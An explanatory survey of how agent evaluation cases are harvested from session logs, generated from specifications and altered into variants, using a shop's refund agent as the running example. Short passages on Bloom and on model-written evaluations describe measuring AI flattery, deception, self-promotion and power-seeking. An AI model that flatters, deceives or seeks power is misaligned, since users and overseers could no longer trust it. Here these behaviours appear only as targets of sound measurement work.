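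In *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built 281 tasks from employees' sessions with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. The logs contained 76,155 sessions in which the agent used tools. They then ran the same pipeline on later logs with 11,638 such sessions and got 34 tasks, a slightly lower yield per session. The method works on new logs, but 34 tasks are too few to distinguish agents with similar success rates. For an agent that solves 60% of them, the standard error is about eight percentage points.

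Renewing the tasks also makes scores hard to compare over time, because a higher score may come from a better agent or from easier tasks. Developers can avoid this by running every agent they want to compare on the same snapshot, or by keeping some tasks from one snapshot to the next.

### SessionFarmer: one task from a whole piece of work

Harvest uses sessions with one prompt, but developers often reveal what they want as they go along. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that 87.6% of their tasks depended on something the developer wrote after the opening message, and about 14% spanned more than one session. Their system, SessionFarmer, built at ShanghaiTech University and ByteDance, combines what the developer wrote across messages and sessions into one self-contained task.

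The public sessions come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collects them from open-source developers who have agreed to log their work. The logging tool links each commit to every session that was open at the time, including unrelated ones. SessionFarmer first groups neighbouring commits that are no more than 24 hours apart and share a session. A language model then compares each session with the code changes and votes three times on whether the session contributed to them. SessionFarmer keeps the session only if all three votes are yes. Next, two independent model calls divide the work into episodes, each with one engineering goal. SessionFarmer keeps an episode only if both calls pick the same starting and final commits. The code before the episode becomes the starting environment, and the difference between the code before and after the episode becomes the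 reference solution.

Part of the environment has to be inferred, because developers' machines have tools that no project file lists. A model proposes missing tools from the commands and messages in the session, and a program discards any proposal whose evidence doesn't appear word for word in the transcript. An agent then installs everything in a container, which has to work offline with both the old and the new code.

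Another agent writes the task statement as a list of requirements and cites the messages behind each one. The requirements may come only from the developer's instructions and the suggestions that the developer approved. The agent consults the final code to see which requirements the developer completed, but not to add new ones. A separate model call checks the statement for omissions and for hints about the solution. Of 336 drafts, 27 still failed this check after two revisions.

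The tests are the hardest part to create. In 57.9% of the public tasks, the original change touched no test files, so an agent has to write tests from scratch. SessionFarmer then refines them in two ways.

The first uses mutants, which are versions of the reference solution that each violate one requirement. The agent that wrote the statement makes up to five, and the tests have to reject all of them. The agent writing the tests never sees the mutants' code. If its tests accept a mutant, it learns only which requirement the mutant violates and under what conditions. In one task, a server was supposed to admit every visitor if its list of permitted addresses was empty. The mutant also admitted everyone when the list contained only address ranges. The first tests missed this because they tried only mixed lists, so the agent added a test with ranges alone. Across all tasks, the first valid sets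 of tests missed 271 of 1,307 mutants.

The second step uses a blind solver, an agent that attempts the task with only the statement and the starting code. The test-writing agent reads the solver's patch and decides whether it meets the requirements. If the test results don't match that decision, the agent revises the tests. This can expose tests that require a function name from the reference solution, which mutants of that solution would never reveal. But the same agent writes the tests and judges the patch, so both steps may miss a requirement it misunderstood.

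To measure the benefit, Lu and colleagues took 30 tasks whose tests had changed during refinement and had GPT-6 Astra label 87 patches from each of two models as correct or incorrect. They then compared the labels with the verdicts of the original and refined tests:

| | GPT-5.6 Terra, original tests | GPT-5.6 Terra, refined tests | GPT-5.5, original tests | GPT-5.5, refined tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
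| Correct patches rejected | 68.0% | 34.0% | 80.9% | 48.9% |
| Incorrect patches accepted | 8.1% | 24.3% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 61.9% | 70.8% | 53.3% | 60.5% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct patches that the tests accept and the share of incorrect patches that they reject, so random guessing would score 50%. Refinement raised it by 7 to 9 points, entirely by reducing false rejections, while false acceptances more than doubled. Of the patches that passed the refined tests, 9 of Terra's 42 and 12 of GPT-5.5's 36 were incorrect according to the labels, which a model supplied. These results cover only the tasks whose first tests needed repair, so the rest of the set may be better. Still, these tests reject a third to a half of correct solutions, which is far too many for gold data.

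The evidence for the task statements is much stronger. SessionFarmer also produced 56 tasks from a company's internal repository, and four engineers who had written the original code audited 28 of these tasks, but not their tests. Two of them reviewed each audited task, for a total of 56 reviews. They accepted the episode's boundaries in 94.6% of the reviews and the choice of sessions in 96.4%. Four reviews stopped there because of a disagreement. In the other 52, the engineers always accepted the task statement and rated it an exact match 84.6% of the time.

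The public benchmark, CropChat, contains 242 tasks from 61 repositories. Each task took an average of 106 minutes of machine time to produce. The best of 12 combinations of model and harness, Kimi K3 in the Codex harness, succeeded in 39.3% of its runs (Pass@1). To succeed, a run must pass the tests and satisfy a judge model that grades code quality, but the judge rejected only 2.1% of the runs that passed the tests. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the tests, which have the weaknesses described above. On 26% of the tasks, every combination failed all three of its attempts, and the pass rates alone can't show how many of those tasks are hard and how many are faulty.

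### Should the agent see the original prompt?

A Harvest prompt can be as vague as a complaint that "the power search filter is not working properly", so the agent has to work out what the developer means before it can write any code. CropChat instead gives its agent a specification, in a statement that averages 374 words.

For long pieces of work, the opening message alone is a poor basis for a test. Lu and colleagues had their system write task statements from different amounts of evidence and compared them with a list of everything the developer had asked for. On tasks that spanned several sessions, statements based on the first message fully covered 26% of the requirements, compared with 54% for those based on the first session and 75% for those based on the whole episode.

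REAP avoids most of this problem by choosing sessions with one prompt. But even a single prompt can leave out something the tests require, and no step in REAP checks for this. The task classifier takes only the prompt as input, and the relevance filter compares the tests with the merged change. Suppose a developer at the lamp shop asks for a limit on refunds, and the merged code reports a breach with an error called RefundTooLarge. A test that checks for this name will fail an agent that enforces the limit correctly but calls the error something else.

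These false rejections might help explain why scores on Harvest are so low. Every task comes from a change to which an agent had already contributed code after a single prompt, yet the best model solved only 58.2%. Scores may also be low because developers edited the code before merging it, or because an agent that succeeds once can fail on the next attempt. Jha and colleagues don't separate these causes.

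Rewriting the prompt makes it easier to hold the agent to every requirement, but it also removes the vagueness that agents face in real use. For this reason, Jain objects to benchmarks that add synthetic requirements. CursorBench keeps its task descriptions short and has agents grade the results, so that different valid solutions can pass. The grader then has the difficult job of deciding what the developer would have accepted. Keeping the original wording makes sense for a team that wants to test whether an agent understands its developers, but a rewritten prompt more clearly tests whether the agent can implement a known design.

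A third option is to keep the conversation going. The developer's recorded replies can't simply be reused, because they may no longer apply when a new agent takes a different path (Kim, Wu and Kim, *SWE-WhatIf*, 2026). In *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives the developer's first request, and a language model plays the developer from then on. The simulated developer steps in only when the agent's work meets conditions taken from the original session, such as a mistake that the real developer had corrected. Four annotators who compared simulated with real conversations mistook the simulated developer for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

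This design can measure how much correction an agent needs, which Harvest and CropChat cannot. The amount of correction may matter to users. When Kim and colleagues replayed 16 people's own sessions with other models, 14 of those people changed their ranking of the models.

SWE-Together also directly tests whether accepted work is correct. Wu and colleagues scored the original patches for 93 tasks with the same rubrics they used for agents, and only 73 passed. About 35% of the unmet goals were things a patch can't contain, such as explaining the change to the user. Some patches were incomplete because the work was spread over several commits. A few accepted solutions were flawed, including one that fixed several parts of the code but left the main bug in place. SessionFarmer found a similar problem when its quality judge rejected 34 of 309 original patches, and it discarded those tasks.

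### What the filters leave out

All of these pipelines keep only a small part of the work they start from:

| Task set | What the agent receives | What decides success | Starting material | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | The developer's exact prompt | Existing fail-to-pass tests | Tens of thousands of merged changes | 132 |
| CropChat | A statement written from the whole episode | Generated tests and a quality judge | 5,851 sessions | 242 |
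| SWE-Together | The first request, then a simulated developer | A judge model with a fixed rubric | 11,260 sessions | 109 |
| RealClawBench | A standalone rewrite of the request | Programs that inspect files and output | 110,170 sessions | 281 |

The remaining tasks are a skewed sample of ordinary work. Harvest excludes changes to documentation or user interfaces, long debugging conversations, and sessions that never led to a merged change. Jha and colleagues expect it to favour clean, well-specified tasks. Some kinds of testable work are also scarce. The relevance filter kept only about 60% of the tasks that involved deleting unused code, because a deletion seldom turns a failing test into a passing one.

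Benchmarks built from accepted changes leave out much of what agents do. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common specific request in their sessions was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for writing new code. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. Session logs can also leave out much of this work if they include only sessions in which the developer commits something. *AgentLogs* (2026) reduces this bias by collecting public agent activity on GitHub whether or not a commit follows.

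Lv and colleagues try to control selection by fixing the mix of tasks before the quality filters run. They then compare the final 281 tasks with the 76,155 sessions on four features: type of task, number of user turns, number of tools available and number of tool calls. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The largest value was 0.0448, so the match is close on these features, but they don't capture everything that the filters select for. For example, a bug fix that needs a private service counts as the same type of task as one that needs only local files, but Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the first is more likely to be filtered out.

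One way to include more kinds of work is to relax the requirement for programmatic tests, though this increases dependence on judge models. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) draws on workplace sessions at an AI start-up, where employees upload files and expect finished documents back. It combines fixed rules with rubrics for text and visual quality, and it keeps 852 of 5,291 recovered tasks.

Reweighting can correct part of the remaining imbalance. If p(c) is the share of real sessions in category c, and r(c) is the agent's pass rate on the tasks in that category, the weighted score is

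S = Σ p(c) · r(c),

summed over all categories. Lv and colleagues define this score for RealClawBench, where rare categories have more tasks than their share of use would justify. It can't help with work for which there are no tasks at all. Suppose that tests can judge 70% of an agent's requests and that the agent succeeds on 60% of those. Its success rate over all requests could then be anywhere between 42% and 72%, depending on the 30% that never became a test.

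## How does a language model write cases from a specification?

A shop about to launch its refund agent has no past sessions to draw on, and even a busy shop has few logs of rare situations. A language model can fill these gaps by writing cases from a specification, such as the refund policy, a description of the tools and a list of situations to test. The danger is that one model may supply the request, the records and the right answer without basing any of them on real data.

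The usual procedure is seeded generation. The developer splits the domain into dimensions, chooses combinations of values, has a model write a case for each combination, removes duplicates, and checks what the finished cases cover.

### A grid for the refund agent

Suppose the shop chooses four dimensions:

- Request type: the item is damaged, the wrong item came, a part is missing, or the customer has changed her mind.
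- Policy condition: the order is inside the 30-day refund period, it is past the period, or a supervisor has to approve the refund.
- Customer's manner: clear, vague or angry.
- Tool state: the refund tool works, or it times out on the first call.

These give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. The shop could write all 72, but a fifth dimension with four values would raise the number to 288. Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which means that any two values from different dimensions occur together in at least one case. The refund grid has 53 such pairs, and 12 cases can cover them all. No smaller set could, because request type and policy condition alone form 12 pairs, and a case contains only one of those. Here is one set that works:

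| | Inside the period | Past the period | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged item | Clear, tool works | Vague, tool times out | Angry, tool works |
| Wrong item | Vague, tool times out | Angry, tool works | Clear, tool times out |
| Missing part | Angry, tool works | Clear, tool times out | Vague, tool works |
| Change of mind | Clear, tool times out | Vague, tool works | Angry, tool times out |

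Pairwise coverage relies on most failures being triggered by a single value or a combination of two. The 12 cases contain only 48 of the 102 possible combinations of three values. They would miss an agent that pays twice only when an angry customer reports a damaged item and the refund tool times out. A developer who worries about that combination has to add a case for it. Impossible pairs also need attention. For example, if the request types included parcels that never arrived, a refund period counted from delivery would make no sense for them.

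The model receives one combination at a time, together with the policy and the database format, and writes the customer's message and the order records. The developer can take the outcome from the policy, so the model doesn't have to decide it.

The coverage check must be done on the finished cases, because models don't always follow the specification. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions for two reading-comprehension tests. After several rounds of prompt revision and automatic filtering, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the questions for one test valid and 88.7% for the other. In the refund grid, a customer meant to be vague might state the order number, the delivery date and the exact amount. A second model or a person can label each finished case without seeing which combination it was written for,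 and any mismatch between the label and that combination reveals a gap in coverage.

### Why a model repeats itself without a grid

If a developer skipped the grid and asked a model for a refund case a thousand times, the most likely situations would keep recurring because every call would start from the same prompt. A model that writes about a polite customer with a damaged item 20% of the time would produce about 200 versions of that case. A situation that the model writes once in a thousand calls, on average, would have a 37% chance of never appearing.

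Asking a model for variety doesn't reliably produce it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) told three models to vary the topic, length and style of the texts they wrote for translation tests. In Bemba and Aymara, two languages that the models write poorly, each model's texts still resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. The English texts didn't show this pattern.

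Cases can also differ in wording while requiring the same work from the agent. A broken lamp and a broken vase make two stories but one test. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, argue that this is a general weakness of writing the story first and working out the tool calls afterwards, because nobody ever explores which sequences of tool calls are possible. Their system, TASTE, reverses the order:

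1. A simple statistical model proposes sequences of tools. It picks each tool according to the ones just before it.
2. A language model labels each sequence plausible or implausible, and the labels update the statistical model. It learns, for example, not to modify a reservation after cancelling it.
3. A clustering program groups 2,000 sequences and picks a representative from each group. It measures how many changes turn one sequence into another, and counts a swap between two similar search tools as a third of a full change.
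4. A language model writes a customer, a request and database records that call for the chosen sequence.
5. Another agent attempts the task with hints, namely the right tool calls in shuffled order with some details missing. If it fails, TASTE regenerates the task.
6. The system makes the task harder, for instance by making the customer less cooperative or adding misleading records such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

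Keren and colleagues used TASTE to build new tasks for the three domains of τ²-bench. The share of distinct tool combinations rose by up to 111%. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the original tasks and between 28% and 61% on the new ones. Part of that drop comes from TASTE's last step, which deliberately makes the tasks harder, so the drop doesn't show how much difficulty the unfamiliar tool sequences add by themselves.

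### Model-written questions and their critics

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published an early large collection of model-written tests in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). One of its datasets contains 24,500 multiple-choice questions about risky tendencies such as seeking power or wealth. People wrote about a third of them, and language models wrote the rest, which crowdworkers spot-checked.

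People and models wrote questions on the same 16 topics. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a critique from a 2024 research programme, compares the two sets using two later models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions in that category and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all 16 topics, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. The critique also reports incorrect answer keys, missing answer choices, and choices that hinted at the answer.

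The human-written questions weren't clearly better, however. A judge model rated them 7.2 out of 10 on average and the model-written ones 8.1, and the human-written questions had errors too. When the critics generated new questions with a newer model, the gap in Haiku's and GPT-3.5's answers shrank to two or three points, but only after they added topics from the human-written questions to the prompt. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to have been about subject matter, since a short definition of power-seeking leaves the writer to decide which situations count, and people and models chose different ones.

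One of the critics' remedies takes little effort and doesn't need a human standard. They told a model to give the best possible answer to each question, judged by the definition of the behaviour, and then the worst. If the model couldn't produce both, the question was often confusing, mislabelled, or so extreme that the model refused to answer.

### Bloom: from a description to a measured rate

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, generates situations in which a model has to act, whereas multiple-choice questions record what the model says it would do. Bloom measures how often a known behaviour occurs, and its sister tool Petri looks for unknown problems.

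Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, start from a seed file. It holds a description of the behaviour, optional example transcripts, the choice of model for each stage, and settings such as the number of turns. For the refund agent, the description might be "pays a refund that the policy forbids because the customer insists". Bloom then runs four stages:

1. Understanding. A model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account.
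2. Ideation. A model writes scenarios that could bring out the behaviour. Each one specifies the situation, the simulated user, the system prompt and an example of what the behaviour might look like.
3. Rollout. A model plays the user and invents the tool results, adapting to what the model under test does. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
4. Judgment. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and can also score qualities such as realism. Another model call then summarises the whole suite.

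The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score at least 7. Bloom writes new scenarios each time it runs, so Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish the seed file with any result.

A diversity setting controls what fraction of the scenarios are separate ideas. At 0.2, a suite of 50 has ten base scenarios and four variations of each. The variations show whether small changes affect the behaviour, but related scenarios may succeed or fail together, so the suite can provide less information than 50 separate scenarios would.

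A Bloom scenario is incomplete as an evaluation case. It has no reference solution, and the rollout model makes up the environment, so there is no database to check for a 40-dollar refund. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend Bloom for behaviours such as flattery or deception, and consider it less suitable for checking whether an agent actually completed a task.

### How well does Bloom measure?

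Nobody knows the true rate of most such behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on Claude models that they had altered with system prompts. They used prompts for ten quirks, such as flattering users or defending the interests of inanimate objects, and hid the prompts from the rollout and judge models. They ran 50 rollouts on each altered model and on its unaltered baseline, and repeated the experiment three times. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the baseline for nine of the ten quirks. For defending objects, Anthropic reports a rate near zero in the baseline and about 70% in the altered model. The exception was self-promotion, which a manual review found to be about as common in the baseline.

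This is a fairly easy test, because the system prompt that created each quirk used the same description that Bloom received in its seed file and wrote its scenarios from. The result shows that Bloom can detect a strong tendency that matches its description. It is much weaker evidence that Bloom can detect faint tendencies, or behaviours that the developer has described badly.

The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, GPT-5 0.47 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.23. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's prompts by studying the mistakes of the two leading models, which probably gave those models an advantage. With 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92.

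A high rank correlation still leaves the elicitation rate uncertain, because it measures only how closely the judge's ordering of transcripts matches people's. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would have the same correlation, but many more rollouts would pass the threshold of 7. Opus agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale, which is somewhat reassuring.

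The choice of model in the other stages changes the results too. When asked for 100 political prompts, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. In another experiment, four models ran the same scenarios on models that had been altered to have quirks. One altered model grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. It scored only about one point above its baseline when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but roughly six points above when the other models did. A developer who used GPT-5 alone might have concluded that the quirk was barely present.

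Comparisons between models were more consistent, though not always. In a study of how much four Claude models favour themselves, Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every setting, but the order of the other three changed considerably with the evaluator's reasoning effort. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for complete agreement, was only 0.38 across the effort levels.

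These checks don't establish that any particular scenario is realistic or that its score is right. The quirk experiment compares rates over 50 rollouts, so a few absurd scenarios would hardly affect the comparison. A single score can also be unstable. When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, the scores of those with middling averages varied a lot between runs. A Bloom transcript with a score of 8 is a good reason to look at an agent's behaviour, but its scenario shouldn't go into a regression suite as a case the agent must pass.

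### When a program works out the answer

A developer can get much firmer outcomes by writing the rules as code. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this for the telecom domain of τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer repair a phone connection. The building block is a small problem with three kinds of function:

- An initialisation function creates the problem, for example by switching on airplane mode.
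- A solution function is a tool call that solves it, in this case switching airplane mode off.
- An assertion function tests the final state, for example whether the phone has service.

Mutually exclusive problems go into the same group. The generator builds a task by taking at most one problem from each group and combining their functions. It then runs the initialisation and solution functions and checks that every assertion holds at the end, and that the task stays unsolved until the last solution function has run. It produced 2,285 tasks from 15 groups. The benchmark uses 114 of them, chosen to balance the types of problem and the number of problems per task.

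This design also gives the developer some control over difficulty. The success rates of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini fell as the number of required actions rose, and were close to zero above seven actions. *Anchor* (2026) shows the same kind of control in business software. Coding agents had five attempts at each task, and at least one attempt succeeded on 70.5% of the tasks that the generator had labelled easy and 22.3% of those it had labelled hard.

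Language models are much worse at hitting a chosen difficulty without such controls. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents an existing task and the record of a model's attempts at it. The agents had 45 minutes to write a new task that the same model would solve between one and four times out of six. They missed that range 75% to 85% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was also the model attempting the tasks, hit the range most often, but only 5 of the 12 tasks it wrote within the range passed the check for defects, which include retelling the old problem with new names and numbers. Staying close to the original is the easiest way to match its difficulty. Luo and colleagues want these tasks for training, but the finding matters just as much for capability cases.

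For the refund agent, a short program can calculate the right refund from the item's price, the delivery date and the policy. The model then only has to turn those facts into a customer's message, but it can still get this wrong. If the delivery was 29 days ago and the model writes "over a month ago", the message contradicts the record, and it's no longer obvious what the agent should do.

Barres and colleagues describe their tasks as provably correct, but the proof covers only the functions. Language models drafted the telecom tools and policy and people refined them, so a mistaken rule that they missed would affect every task built on it. The simulated customer also causes errors. In 3 of 50 telecom conversations, reviewers found that it made a mistake that prevented the agent from succeeding. That 6% rate is lower than the 12% in the older retail domain, but an agent that did everything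 right would still fail about that often.

### Generating the evaluation from the agent's code

All of these methods require the developer to know what to measure. EvalAgent, which Zhou and colleagues built at Amazon, works that out from the agent's source code and traces. It plans a few metrics, writes test inputs, adds logging to the agent, collects traces, writes the scoring program and produces a report. At each stage it loads written instructions and code templates that the researchers call evaluation skills.

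Ordinary coding assistants did badly at this job. One assistant planned the evaluation before writing it. It produced an average of 12 metrics per agent, and its programs often didn't follow the plan. For a travel-planning agent, the scoring program only searched for 30 action verbs, so the sentence "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit.

Zhou and colleagues tested EvalAgent on 20 agents, with two sets of requirements for each. On the first attempt, 65% of its evaluations ran and gave meaningful output, compared with 30% for the plan-first assistant and 17.5% for a single prompt to the same model. Three experts preferred EvalAgent's work to the plan-first assistant's in 79.5% of comparisons. More than half of EvalAgent's failures came from one mistake in using a software library, and correcting it would raise the success rate to an estimated 87.5%.

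Those figures measure whether the evaluation is usable, which is a lower standard than whether its verdicts are right. A scoring program can run without errors and still pass the 4,417-dollar refund. The experiments also used traces collected in advance, so they didn't test how well EvalAgent writes its own test inputs.

### Are generated cases too easy?

The main objection to model-written tests is that they can look good and still be too easy. Gill and colleagues compared generated questions with the human-written originals from two datasets, CondaQA, which tests understanding of negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. Researchers in the field often preferred the generated questions because they followed the guidelines more closely. But the generated questions were easier for models. The accuracy of o3-mini was 72.4% on the original CondaQA questions and 83.1% on the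 generated ones, and its scores on DROP were 74.3 and 90.9.

The ranking of the models changed as well. On a strict CondaQA measure that requires correct answers to every variant of a question, Llama 3.3 was the best of five models on the human-written version and the worst on the generated one. The samples were small, so chance may explain some of this change. The generated version also included only questions on which at least two of three annotators gave the same answer, which may have excluded some hard ones. Still, a developer who used the generated version to choose a model could easily have chosen the wrong one.

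One likely reason is that models write unusually helpful questions. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared tests for systems that look up documents before answering, and found that generated questions were generally more specific and technical than those of real users, which were often general or vague. A model asked to play a customer seeking a refund will tend to give the order number, the item and the amount in one message, whereas a real customer may write only "this came smashed" and leave the agent to find out the rest.

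Generated tests can still be hard. A model can start from a solution and hide it, which lets it write tasks that it couldn't solve, as with TASTE's tasks. Real source material can also help. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), models wrote questions from real documents, and other models' accuracy on these questions had a correlation of 0.743 with those models' accuracy on human-written questions. But the result depended on which model wrote the questions. In one case, GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that nearly every model got almost all of them right, and the correlation fell to 0.276.

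Answers generated from documents can be wrong too. *GTA* (2026) generates long tasks for web agents from pairs of web pages. When people compared 100 of its answers with the source pages, they confirmed 87. That accuracy may be good enough for a rough comparison of two very different agents, but not for a regression suite.

### Do models do better on their own tests?

A generated test may also favour the model that wrote it. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in four less widely used languages, translate all three models' texts into English, and grade the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first on its own test. When an independent program did the grading, the bias shrank but didn't disappear, so some of it came from the texts.

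The advantage was much smaller when the models wrote in languages they handle well. In a separate test with open-ended chat prompts, it was close to zero in English and Korean. A model's stylistic habits are therefore less of a concern for teams working in English than the main result suggests.

Incorrect answer keys are a bigger worry. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, studied seven models on tests of mathematics and language understanding. They define the self-bias of a model M as

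B(M) = R(M, own test) − R(M, human-written test),

where R is the model's score divided by the average score of a set of reference models. The average bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was exactly average on human-written mathematics questions would thus look about 10% better than average on its own.

Yuan and colleagues then separated three causes of the bias: incorrect answer keys, the choice of subjects, and the style of writing. Incorrect answer keys accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake in the answer key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and so gets credit for a wrong answer. The exact shares are uncertain because part of the breakdown used o3-mini in place of human annotators. If the same is true of agent cases, calculating the refund with a program would remove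 the largest source of bias.

When no program can work out the answer, Yuan and colleagues have several models pool their lists of topics, rewrite one another's questions, and recheck their answer keys against one another's answers. The final test draws more questions from the models whose results agree best with the group's. This raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. The method can't correct a mistake that all the models share, such as misreading an ambiguous refund policy in the same way.

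Filtering for variety also helps reduce bias. For all three models, Xu and colleagues found less bias from the choice of texts when they kept the 50 most varied of a model's 200 texts than when they kept the 50 most repetitive. They also found that strong models ranked much weaker ones consistently, with one exception, but remained biased when they ranked one another. So if one company's model wrote the shop's 12 cases, the shop can fairly safely act on a large gap between two other companies' agents, but not on a narrow win for an agent built on that model.

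## How are new cases made by altering existing ones?

A shop that trusts a few of its refund test cases can make more by altering them. This is less work than writing new ones because the environment and checker already work. But the developer has to know how each change affects the correct outcome. A change may leave the outcome the same, shift it by an amount a program can calculate, or require a different kind of response.

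| Right outcome | Typical changes | Refund example | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Rewording, renaming, reordering, irrelevant detail | The customer adds that the lamp was a present for her sister. The refund is still 40 dollars. | Keep it |
| Changes in a computable way | New amounts, dates or quantities | The lamp costs 65 dollars in both the order and the message. The refund is 65 dollars. | Recalculate the expected values |
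| Becomes a different kind of response | A tool fails, information is missing, the task becomes impossible | The refund tool is down all day. The agent should tell the customer so and not claim to have paid. | Write a new one |

The rule for harmless changes is simple. If x is the original case, t a change that preserves its meaning, and y(x) the right outcome for x, then

y(t(x)) = y(x).

The idea of altering existing cases comes from metamorphic testing, in which programmers check how a program's outputs relate to one another when they can't easily say what each output should be. *CheckList* (2020) applied it to language software, using templates to generate inputs that should all get the same answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) put new names and numbers into school mathematics problems. When the numbers change the correct answer, the new one can be computed. For agents, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta,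 2026) compares the final state of the environment and ignores the wording of the reply.

Two runs can agree and both be wrong. An agent that refunds 4,417 dollars for both wordings is consistent even if that amount is wrong, so the developer still needs the original checker. An agent that ignores the message and always refunds 40 dollars would also pass every test with a harmless change. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore adds a control that changes the problem's meaning.

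### Harmless changes that alter the answer

A language model might reword "The lamp in order 4417 arrived broken" as "The lamp in order 4417 broke". If the shop's policy covers goods damaged in delivery but not lamps that customers drop, the agent should now ask what happened. The old checker still requires a 40-dollar refund, so it will fail an agent that asks first.

Such errors are fairly rare, but they matter when the measured effect is small. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), annotators checked 328 paraphrased agent instructions and accepted 319 (97.3%) as equivalent to the originals. Most of the nine they rejected left it unclear which object the agent should use, and one had replaced "fork" with "tine". At that rate, a developer who writes five paraphrases for each of 100 cases will get about 14 faulty ones.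 If the agent's pass rate is three percentage points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, the faulty ones could account for nearly all of the difference.

Changes that a program can compute fail differently, because the program may miss one of the places where a value appears. The lamp's price appears in the order record, the customer's message and the checker, so a program that updates only two of them makes the case inconsistent.

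### How much does rewording matter?

In Gupta's own experiment, an agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of its runs with the original instructions and in 88.1% with instructions that were reordered, paraphrased, padded with distractions or corrected halfway through. That is 14 fewer successes in 160 runs. But those runs covered only 20 tasks, with eight runs each, so two bad variants could have caused the whole drop. A correction in the middle of a task can also change what the user wants.

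Coding offers better evidence. In *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang rewrote benchmark issues in the style of real requests to coding assistants. Kim, Gwon and colleagues write in *RealSWE* (2026) that this rewriting changed several properties of each issue at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the agents. Their benchmark separates what a request contains from how the user phrases it.

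They began with 718 real first requests from developers. In 88% of these, the developer stated the problem and added little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the sentences of each benchmark issue by type, such as the problem, the steps to reproduce it and the desired behaviour. The model rewrote the issues in a casual style, and the researchers could include or leave out each type of information. This gave them 381 families of variants. The variants in each family share the same code and tests.

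The average solve rate of seven models was 6.4 percentage points lower on variants that matched real requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth to second. None of the seven was a leading model at the time, so stronger models may handle the variants better.

The casual style did not cause the lower scores. When Kim and colleagues changed only the style and kept all the information, the average effect for four of the models was 0.0 points on bug fixes and −1.8 on feature requests, and none of the individual differences was statistically significant. Removing the description of the desired behaviour from bug reports lowered scores by another 8 points. Removing the reproduction steps, environment details and miscellaneous information lowered them by only 1.8 points in total.

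Some of the 6.4-point drop could be false rejections, because the tests may require something that the request doesn't mention, as can happen with Harvest's prompts. The right response to such a request may well be to ask a question, but the variant keeps a checker that suits only harmless changes.

### Humanity's First Exam: repeats and close variants together

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined variants with repeated runs. The benchmark contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one newly written original and three variants. The variants test the same skill as the original but sometimes have a different answer. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

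The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. If c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of correct answers out of six, a family's score is

∏ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score is severe. A model that gets 23 of the 24 answers right earns 5/15, or a third, for that family.

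GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and had a family pass^4 of 92.4%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

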